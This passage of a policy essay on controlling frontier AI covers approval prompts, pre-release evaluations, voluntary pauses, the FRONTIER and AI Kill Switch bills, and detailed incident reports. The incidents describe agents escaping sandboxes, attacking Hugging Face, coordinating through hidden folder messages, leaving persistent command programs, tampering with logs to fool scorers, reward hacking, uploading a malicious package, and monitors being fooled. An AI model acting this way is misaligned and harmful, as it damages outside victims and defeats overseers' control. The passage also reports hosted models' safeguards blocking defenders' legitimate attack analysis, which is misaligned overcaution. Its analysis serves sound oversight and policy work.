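Green would require a government agency to justify an algorithm before adopting it, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and submit both to the public for review and approval. His evidence comes from tools such as risk scores for criminal defendants. Checking an account number against an invoice is easier than judging whether a stranger will reoffend, so approval of payments may deserve more credit than he gives human oversight in general. But the same demand makes sense for AI agents, and a company that counts human approval as a safeguard should first have to show its *d*.

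The employee who signed is an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system. One of Elish's examples is the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash.

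Another example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level in the reactor. The operators relied on a reading from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that the headlines left out the people who designed the control room and the managers who had put up with clogged filters for weeks.

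An approval prompt can easily create a moral crumple zone. Suppose the bookkeeper approves the Rotterdam transfer as her 140th request of the day, on a screen that shows the new account number but not the old one. The new account belongs to a fraudster. If the log records only her name and the time, a court can use it as good evidence against her but not against the software company that designed the screen. A fuller log would let the court divide the blame more fairly.

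Where the approver works also matters. Kenyan courts can question the bookkeeper and her employer. If the software company sent the requests to a review centre in Manila, the money would still leave a Kenyan account, but the reviewers would answer to a Philippine employer and would know nothing about the supplier. For grave actions, a government could therefore require at least one approver who works under the law of the country where the loss would fall. For a payment, that could be the country where the paying account is held, although a supplier in the Netherlands would also lose money if it went unpaid.

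Such a rule would be expensive for a company whose agent acts in 30 countries. The company might leave the smaller markets, or hire one person in each to click through hundreds of requests and take the blame for a foreign system. To prevent such scapegoating, the rule would have to give approvers a manageable workload and real authority to refuse, and keep the provider liable for anything the approval screen hides from them.

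Even then, it would protect only countries where the company expects its agent to act. OpenAI did not plan for its agent to enter an Australian Medicare portal, so it would have had no approver there. If OpenAI's software had held the agent's first request to the portal for approval, the decision would have gone to an OpenAI employee in San Francisco.

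## Evaluation before training continues and before release

Human judgement has a better chance of working in these evaluations than at any approval prompt, because a developer releases a frontier model only a few times a year, while a bookkeeper may face 140 approval requests in a day. The weak point is that developers make the decisions themselves. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic relied almost entirely on their own judgement when they paused, restarted and released models.

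### From a threshold to a decision

The developer first writes down what result would make it stop. OpenAI does this in its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, with "Critical" above "High". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a general instruction. Words such as "many" and "hardened" require judgement, so two honest assessors could disagree about the same model.

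The developer then runs tests. OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's abilities exceed the test, and Astra might have seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts also had it attack a hardened browser, and it escaped the browser and ran commands on the underlying computer.

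Such results show what a model can do, but the developer also needs a safety case to show that releasing it is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, so a company would also have to explain why a model is safe enough to train.

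*Path to Astra* contains the outline of a safety case, an argument that Astra's safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough for release. It covers both criminals using the model and the model acting without permission. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59% for Sol. To test for unauthorised action, OpenAI set "honeypots", tempting targets outside the assigned task. Sol pursued them in 56% of tests and Astra in none.

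The argument also has to include reasons why the evidence supports the claim. An attacker whom Astra refuses can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would have about even odds of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other filters behind the model's own refusals, so the true odds could be much lower. They could also be higher for a skilled attacker.

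Finally, someone decides whether work stops, continues or continues with limits. OpenAI chose to continue with limits. It gave a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities and gave ordinary users a more restricted version.

Other developers should follow OpenAI in tightening controls when they cannot rule out critical capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule them out in Astra and was tightening its controls on that basis. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did have them. Waiting for proof could have left the model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

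### What would make the brake enforceable

All of this is voluntary until someone outside the company can require it. An outside evaluator has to run or check the tests, because a company can choose easy ones. The evaluator needs access to the model without its safeguards, and to records and staff, or it will see only what the company wants to show. The decision to launch should belong to someone who gains nothing from it, and launching against that decision has to cost the company more than it earns.

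An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that three developers had set conditions for halting development and deployment, but had said only that they intended to explore outside oversight. The people who decide are mostly insiders. *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025) lists OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reports to the company's leadership and a board committee, and several internal councils at Google DeepMind. At Anthropic, high-risk cases go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company. Most of these people would pass the five-question test of control, but the test does not cover the interest many of them have in the launch.

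In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency able to block or withdraw a model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. His example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft before airlines can fly them. The example is awkward because the FAA left much of the certification of the 737 Max to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. An agency that depends on a company's engineers for its evidence may not know when to use its power.

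### What OpenAI held back

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It delayed its largest planned run for longer while it checked the models' behaviour in smaller runs. The new monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading developer has committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

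So a company can stop expensive training without a law requiring it. But OpenAI chose what to pause, wrote the conditions for restarting and judged whether it had met them. Even the White House knew of the delay only because OpenAI "voluntarily informed" it, an official told Axios. Outsiders cannot tell whether the conditions were strict or the pause just lasted as long as the engineering work took.

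OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the company's internet controls and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The fact that OpenAI needed another pause within a month suggests the August checks missed something.

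Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is the best evidence in favour of voluntary brakes, since OpenAI gave up a planned product and not just a few weeks of training. But outsiders learned of the decision from a newspaper, and without the test results they cannot tell how badly the model did or what score OpenAI would require to release it.

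### What Anthropic held back

Anthropic used brakes during training before it had disclosed any break-in. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in February the company discarded three days of training on its model Mythos Preview after signs of reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without doing the task. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. In April the company spent about a month without making changes to its training environments, the tasks and settings in which a model practises. It found faults in more than 10% of them and returned those to use only after repairing them. In the summer it paused higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still on hold at the end of August.

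Anthropic was therefore willing to stop on early evidence. Its account also shows that approval fatigue can affect the people who check a whole model. By spring the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers dismissed some of the automated monitors' correct warnings as false alarms.

That same February, Anthropic dropped a much stronger promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This removes the brake when the race is close, which is also when a company has most reason to cut corners. Anthropic needed only to revise its own policy document to make the change.

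Anthropic still paused some training that summer, even without the pledge. But the pause covered only parts of its work and lasted a few weeks, while the old pledge would have required it to stop work on a whole model until the safeguards were in place.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. By mid-October six employees of METR, the auditing non-profit, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing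 the redacted material. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has less access and needs permission to publish.

This gives Anthropic an outside evaluator with good access, but leaves the launch decision with the company. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares the researchers to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks. Those inspectors report to an authority that can restrict the bank, while METR can only publish. Bad publicity might delay a launch if it comes early enough, and METR has asked for timely publication.

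Both companies also choose their evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture first and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. Accenture would not meet the standard proposed in an open letter by a group of evaluators, who argued that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company under review. METR is a better choice, but Reuters also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic later became more open in the talks, according to a person familiar with them.

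### What American law can hold back

American law matters most for this brake because so many frontier developers are American, although the European Union has some powers over foreign providers. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House that commits them to independent audits. The accord is voluntary and cannot hold back a release. A few months earlier, President Trump set up federal reviews of new models by executive order. ArcaMax describes these as voluntary too, and they cannot hold back a release either.

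Illinois passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, lists SB 315 among the state laws on transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting that the federal bill is meant to displace. Such rules can force a company to reveal a bad result, but the company may then launch anyway.

Two Californian bills, at least as drafted in 2025, would also have let developers decide whether to release their models. Under SB 813, developers could choose to have their models certified by state-approved private bodies, and certification would have given them some protection in court. Developers could still release a model without a certificate, but they would not get that protection. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct, but it gave them no power over releases.

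The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could hold back a release. Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verifier and give it unredacted records whenever it asked. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, provisionally for 45 days and then for 90 days. Renewing the suspension would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and the developer could then go to court.

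A company would still choose its own verifier. To discourage verifiers from being lenient, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

Breaking an emergency order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. A developer enters the top tier when its revenue reaches $5 billion over three years, or about $4.6 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation would be more than twice its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 7% of daily revenue, and the threat of prosecution would probably matter more.

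The bill's main limitation is that companies never need permission to release a model. The government can intervene only against a present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The Medicare break-in was far below that threshold. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that supports the bill, wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their protection before a catastrophe is imminent.

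The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't require the victims to be American, so a danger to people in Kenya could justify an order. But incident reports would go to a federal official and to any state attorney general who asked for them, and Trahan's summary doesn't mention any right for foreign governments to receive them.

### When the test does the damage

Testers have to switch off a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, so the version under test can be more dangerous than the one the public gets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how its models broke into the real systems of three organisations during testing. The models were playing "capture the flag", an exercise in which they break into fictional computers to find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration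 at Irregular, the outside firm that ran the environment, had left the connection open.

In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling a fictional company's employees to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The model had noted that this would be a real attack on the real internet, but then persuaded itself that everything was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.

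Anthropic's July report does not identify the three organisations' countries. People all over the world install software from PyPI, so the countries at risk depended on who downloaded the package during that hour. None of those countries' governments had a say in the test. Public evaluators can cause the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet in its own test, and the model took unauthorised actions there.

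Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic identified the three incidents on 24 July and sent notifications on 27 July, whereas OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for 29 days before telling Australia. But Anthropic's first search, of 141,006 test runs, missed another incident from January. The company found it only in August, and then scanned about 481 million transcripts for more.

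Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until its partners accepted new rules. By default, tests now run in a sealed environment without internet access. Before the real test, the model tries to break out under close supervision, so that people can fix any holes it finds. Testers should also check that the task has a solution, because agents that cannot finish an exercise often look for a way around it. They should tell the model that it should not access the internet, rather than that it has no internet access.

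### Models that believe they are in a test

An evaluation is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it will afterwards. The usual fear is that a model will recognise a test and behave better during it. A model can also mistake real systems for a test and behave worse, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems while insisting that they were part of an exercise.

In July Anthropic largely accepted Mythos 5's stated belief and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It withdrew that reading in a later assessment, after researchers had rerun the model from points in the original transcript with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that it had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.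 Another model, which had stopped by itself in the original incident, kept attacking in most reruns.

The company then built a simulated copy of the PyPI scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. A safe test has to be a simulation, so it cannot easily show what a model would do if it knew that the victims were real.

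Astra's perfect score on the honeypots is similarly ambiguous, because the model may have shown restraint or may have recognised a trap. A sensible decision-maker would ask for reruns with altered evidence and trust a clean result less when the model had good reason to suspect a test. Reading the model's reasoning helps only up to a point. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's written reasoning convinced the monitor too that nothing was real.

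### Dangerous use before release

A decision about release can't prevent harm that a model does before release, while the company is using it internally. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal was an internal model, and so was one of the Claude models in the July report. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with Californian and European law, applies its risk process to models in public use but only "in some cases" to internal use. The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to suspend internal use, though again only in an emergency.

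It is better to evaluate a new model before it first gets tools or an internet connection, and again as training makes it more capable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* was written mainly with internal deployment in mind. OpenAI now accepts that a model could act without permission during development as well as after release.

OpenAI's current brake on internal work may still be too slow. Before August, its monitoring did not cover every training run and internal use that involved tools. OpenAI now aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. Staff are then expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The pause could therefore come an hour after detection, which is about as long as the Medicare break-in took. Anthropic's new monitor for test environments acts sooner. It blocks a suspicious action before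 it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

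## Shutting down a system that is already running

OpenAI's new one-hour limit on suspicious activity starts only when a monitor detects the activity. When the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the alert that led OpenAI to stop them came eight days after they first took secrets from Hugging Face's servers and six days after Hugging Face shut them out. Even an instant off switch would have come too late to prevent the theft. An emergency shutdown also depends on other steps, such as detection, which often take longer than the switch itself.

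### Seven stages

1. Detect: a person or a monitoring program notices that a system is doing something it should not.
2. Attribute: people work out which system it is and who runs it.
3. Decide: someone with authority judges whether to stop it, and how much of it to stop.
4. Order: the decision reaches whoever can act on it.
5. Carry out: they block, slow or switch off the system.
6. Verify: someone checks that no copy is still running and that nothing the system started is still going.
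7. Restore: someone decides whether it may run again, and under what conditions.

A shutdown button speeds up the fifth stage and perhaps the fourth. The other stages depend on monitoring, good records and people who know what they are allowed to decide. A company can stop its own agent within seconds of deciding to. When the victim, the operator and the authorities are in different countries, just tracing the agent to its operator can take weeks. Australia learned whose agent had broken into Medicare only because OpenAI wrote to say so.

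### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing several models, with some of their safeguards switched off, on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents worked in separate closed environments without direct internet access, but all could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a storage service on OpenAI's network.

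Some of the tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory by creating folders with the messages as names. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

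The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that the agents had quickly worked out how to generate the correct answers. But the agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the answers, so they attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

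| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights over Artifactory. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop. |
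| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity makes Artifactory crash. Staff discover the intrusion and take the service offline. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume, using a rebuilt Artifactory. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face access keys in a public dataset and shares them. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives an agent secret settings, including passwords. |
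| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd activity on its own network. |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the ExploitGym runs. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible. |
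| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down the whole family of research models. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version that it had missed. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of its source code. They took roughly 17,600 actions in total, 7,677 of them on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an account of Hugging Face's own timeline. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

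The attack had weakened before Hugging Face ended it. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs stopped at the same time, including those of every central coordinator the investigators had identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why the runs stopped.

### Where the time went

OpenAI had excluded its own response from the outside investigation, so the account of the delays below comes from OpenAI, except for Hugging Face's role in them.

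| Stage | Measured from and to | Delay | Would a button have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | First secrets taken from Hugging Face to OpenAI's alert | 8 days 7 hours | No |
| Attribute | Hugging Face cutting off the agents to OpenAI recognising them as its own | 7 days | No |
| Decide and order | OpenAI's alert to the first runs stopping | 5 hours 34 minutes | A little |
| Carry out | First runs stopping to the model family being reported shut down | About 4 days | Yes |
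| Verify | That report to the shutdown of the missed version | 6 days | No |
| Restore | Artifactory's return to the agents' next escape | 1 day 23 hours | No |

The alert on 19 July concerned agents misusing accounts inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face noticed that attack much sooner, using a language model to pick out real threats among its security alerts, and shut the agents out on the third day.

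At first, Hugging Face could not tell who had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) listed both a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed and an open-weight model as possibilities. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether OpenAI's own data was safe. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI later found Hugging Face passwords in files that its agents had stored elsewhere. Within a day of finding the passwords, the two companies had linked the attack to OpenAI. Until then, a minister with the power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to contact.

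Both companies also had good reason to cooperate. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would be an international crisis. Tracing the attack to its source would then require an American victim and a Chinese developer to exchange server records, perhaps while their governments accused each other.

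The worst decision came on 27 June, when staff advised against stopping the run even though they had noticed the activity and traced it to the right test. The first theft from Hugging Face was still about two weeks away. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. A written rule that any agent found outside its test environment must be stopped might have helped where a stop button would not, because staff saw no reason to press one.

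The restart was nearly as bad. OpenAI had Artifactory offline on 5 July and knew that agents had taken it over. It blocked the routes they had used, rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face came from runs that began that day or later, so keeping the tests off for another week would have prevented it. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the agents' messages were.

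A shutdown button could have helped on 19 July. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop, agents read 956 passwords and other secrets from an OpenAI store, took over an underlying machine and created an administrator account. If OpenAI's one-hour limit had been in force, the runs would have stopped at about 13:03, before any of this happened. The earlier stop would have protected OpenAI but made no difference to Hugging Face, which had already been safe from the agents for six days.

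The agents' speed was less of a problem than the argument for automatic brakes suggests. After they got back onto the internet on 8 July, more than three days passed before they took anything from Hugging Face's servers. That is enough time for people to decide whether to shut them down, if someone alerts them. Once the agents could run commands there, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

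OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but it is flattering because the company improved its search for this behaviour after seeing what had happened. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if the people it alerts do not respond, which would work like the dead-man's device on a train.

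### How much to switch off

Switching off a whole model is the most drastic of several measures. An operator can block one user, which is enough if a criminal is misusing an otherwise sound system. It can remove a capability, such as running code or browsing the web, while customers keep using the model to write letters. It can cut a model's computing power, so that fewer agents run or each works more slowly. This gives people time to investigate, although a slow agent may still do the damage eventually. It can also return to an earlier model, which keeps dependent services running if the earlier one doesn't have the same fault. OpenAI stopped the research model behind most of the attack and the models derived from it.

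Operators do not have to take these measures in order of severity. When an agent is breaking into other people's computers, the operator should cut its network access first, because this quickly prevents further damage to outside systems and is easy to reverse. The operator can then decide what to do with the model.

An operator needs to be able to cut both an agent's network access and its link to the model, two controls named in the August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. An agent cut off from its model cannot choose its next step, but a program it has already started may keep running. If the operator cuts only the network access, that program cannot reach the outside world, but the agent can go on damaging whatever it can reach locally.

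Even making both cuts does not remove what the agent has already sent. On 11 July an agent installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds from a public dataset. If OpenAI had switched off all its models that evening, the program would have kept checking for commands, and the stolen passwords would have worked until Hugging Face changed them. The agents also left "trip-wires", automatic processes that would send information to the message board after the agent that set them had finished its task.

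Later agents can use what earlier ones leave behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key left over from the earlier attack and used it to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. OpenAI then had to remove 22 administrator accounts and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

Verification therefore has to include the victims' computers, which the operator usually has no right to inspect. The operator can tell the victims what its agent did and give them its records, but the victims have to change the passwords and remove the programs themselves.

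### The AI Kill Switch Act

The leading American proposal for emergency shutdown is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would cover AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at American cloud prices, if the company also offers the system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A company that only publishes its weights would probably not be covered, although the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the Act's definitions every year.

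If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the law would not cover a model released in March until the following January at the earliest, because the model would have earned nothing the year before. This gap matters because people know least about the faults of new models. Congress could avoid it by counting the company's revenue from all its AI systems.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider whether to require milder measures, including slowing a system, disabling a capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version.

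Four kinds of incident would allow DHS to intervene:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

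The company would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The panel advising California's governor proposed 48 hours, which makes more sense when passwords stolen by an agent may still work.

Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. DHS would then verify compliance, for example through an audit or inspection, a step that many kill switch proposals leave out.

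A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would have 60 days from the order to challenge it in a federal appeals court in Washington.

Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, twice the FRONTIER Act's maximum for a single violation. Other violations could cost up to $2 million a day.

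The bill has support in both parties. PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that tracks the bill, lists 12 co-sponsors, including two Republicans. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported on 26 November that the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the current Congress ends in early January. If the bill does not pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it.

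His chances should improve in the new Congress, where he will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto, and President Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

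### Would the Act have covered the attack?

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI admitted its agents' involvement, so lawmakers did not draft the bill in response to the attack, which may help explain why it fits the attack so badly.

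Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and ExploitGym was a structured test. A government lawyer could reply that the test covered only the test environment, which never included Hugging Face's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) supports this reply because it requires a controlled environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI would also have a good argument.

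Another problem is that the bill applies to technology that a company offers to others. The research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, and only a few OpenAI employees used it. OpenAI did sell GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part, and one of Sol's agents ran code on a Hugging Face server. If the exclusion for tests did not apply, DHS might have been able to order OpenAI to stop Sol but not the research model. The Medicare break-in raises the same two problems because it also involved an internal model under test.

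Without these exclusions, the attack would probably qualify because the agents were pursuing a goal OpenAI had not intended, even though it killed nobody and there is no sign that it cost $100 million. Some agents also tampered with the records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found successful tampering in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of it on a small scale and apparently meant to fool the automatic scorer, not human reviewers. It is also legally unclear whether an automatic scorer counts as a "monitoring mechanism".

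The bill would close most of the gap if it excluded a test only as long as the test's effects stay inside the test environment, and if it also covered models that a company uses only internally.

Even then, an order would have come too late for Hugging Face. The secretary can act only after determining that an incident "has occurred", and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents until a week after the attack had ended. Counting from that day, it would have had until 4 August to report, and it had already shut the model down by then. The bill's audits might have been more useful here than its shutdown order, since an inspector might have found the missed version before 29 July. An inspector might also have objected to the 7 July restart, if OpenAI had reported what its staff had found two days earlier.

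### Problems with the switch

OpenAI could have stopped all of the July agents from making decisions, because every new decision came from a model running at OpenAI. This was true even though the agents worked not only from OpenAI's computers but also through a customer's account at the cloud company Modal, an outside storage account and Hugging Face's own servers. Critics say there is no single place to shut a running system down. They are right about what the agents had left on other computers, and the objection applies fully to published or stolen weights. It also has some force within a company, as OpenAI needed six more days to find the last version of its own model.

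A shutdown control is also an attractive target. On 19 July the agents obtained passwords used by the tool that monitors OpenAI's network. An intruder with that much access might disable a shutdown control on the same network, or use it to cut off millions of customers. The control should therefore run on separate machines with separate accounts. A company could let any responder stop one agent, but require two people to stop a service used around the world. The second approval would take a few minutes, so the responder should be able to cut the agent's network access while waiting. The bill leaves such details to DHS.

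A shutdown can also harm the businesses and hospitals that depend on the model. TechRepublic raises this concern about companies, and Hugging Face's experience shows that even a partial restriction can hurt the victims of an attack. When its staff tried to use hosted models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked their requests because the material contained real attack commands. They used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines instead. If a government responds to a cyberattack by making a developer disable its model's cybersecurity skills, it may take those skills away from the people repairing the damage. Approved defenders should keep their access, and important services should have a tested backup. The bill tells DHS to consider backups and the risk to critical infrastructure, but that doesn't ensure that a hospital will have a working backup.

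A company could also pass every test of its switch and still be unsafe. No law guarantees that developers can shut down their most powerful systems, according to a statement of support published by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That is a real gap, but OpenAI's worst mistakes in June and July were leaving a test running and restarting it too soon. The rejected British amendment would at least have required regular exercises. American rules could go further and require companies to record every decision not to stop after a serious alert and have a second person review it the same day. Under such a rule, someone would have had to defend the 27 June decision while it could still be reversed.

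Governments may also misuse the power, and the bill's definition of loss of control makes this easier. A model meets the definition if it pursues an unintended goal, even if nobody is harmed. Models often do this when they find a shortcut to a reward, and OpenAI says every current frontier language model has this problem. Although the bill is too narrow to cover the Hugging Face attack, it is so broad that a hostile administration could use everyday faults as a legal reason to act against almost any large developer.

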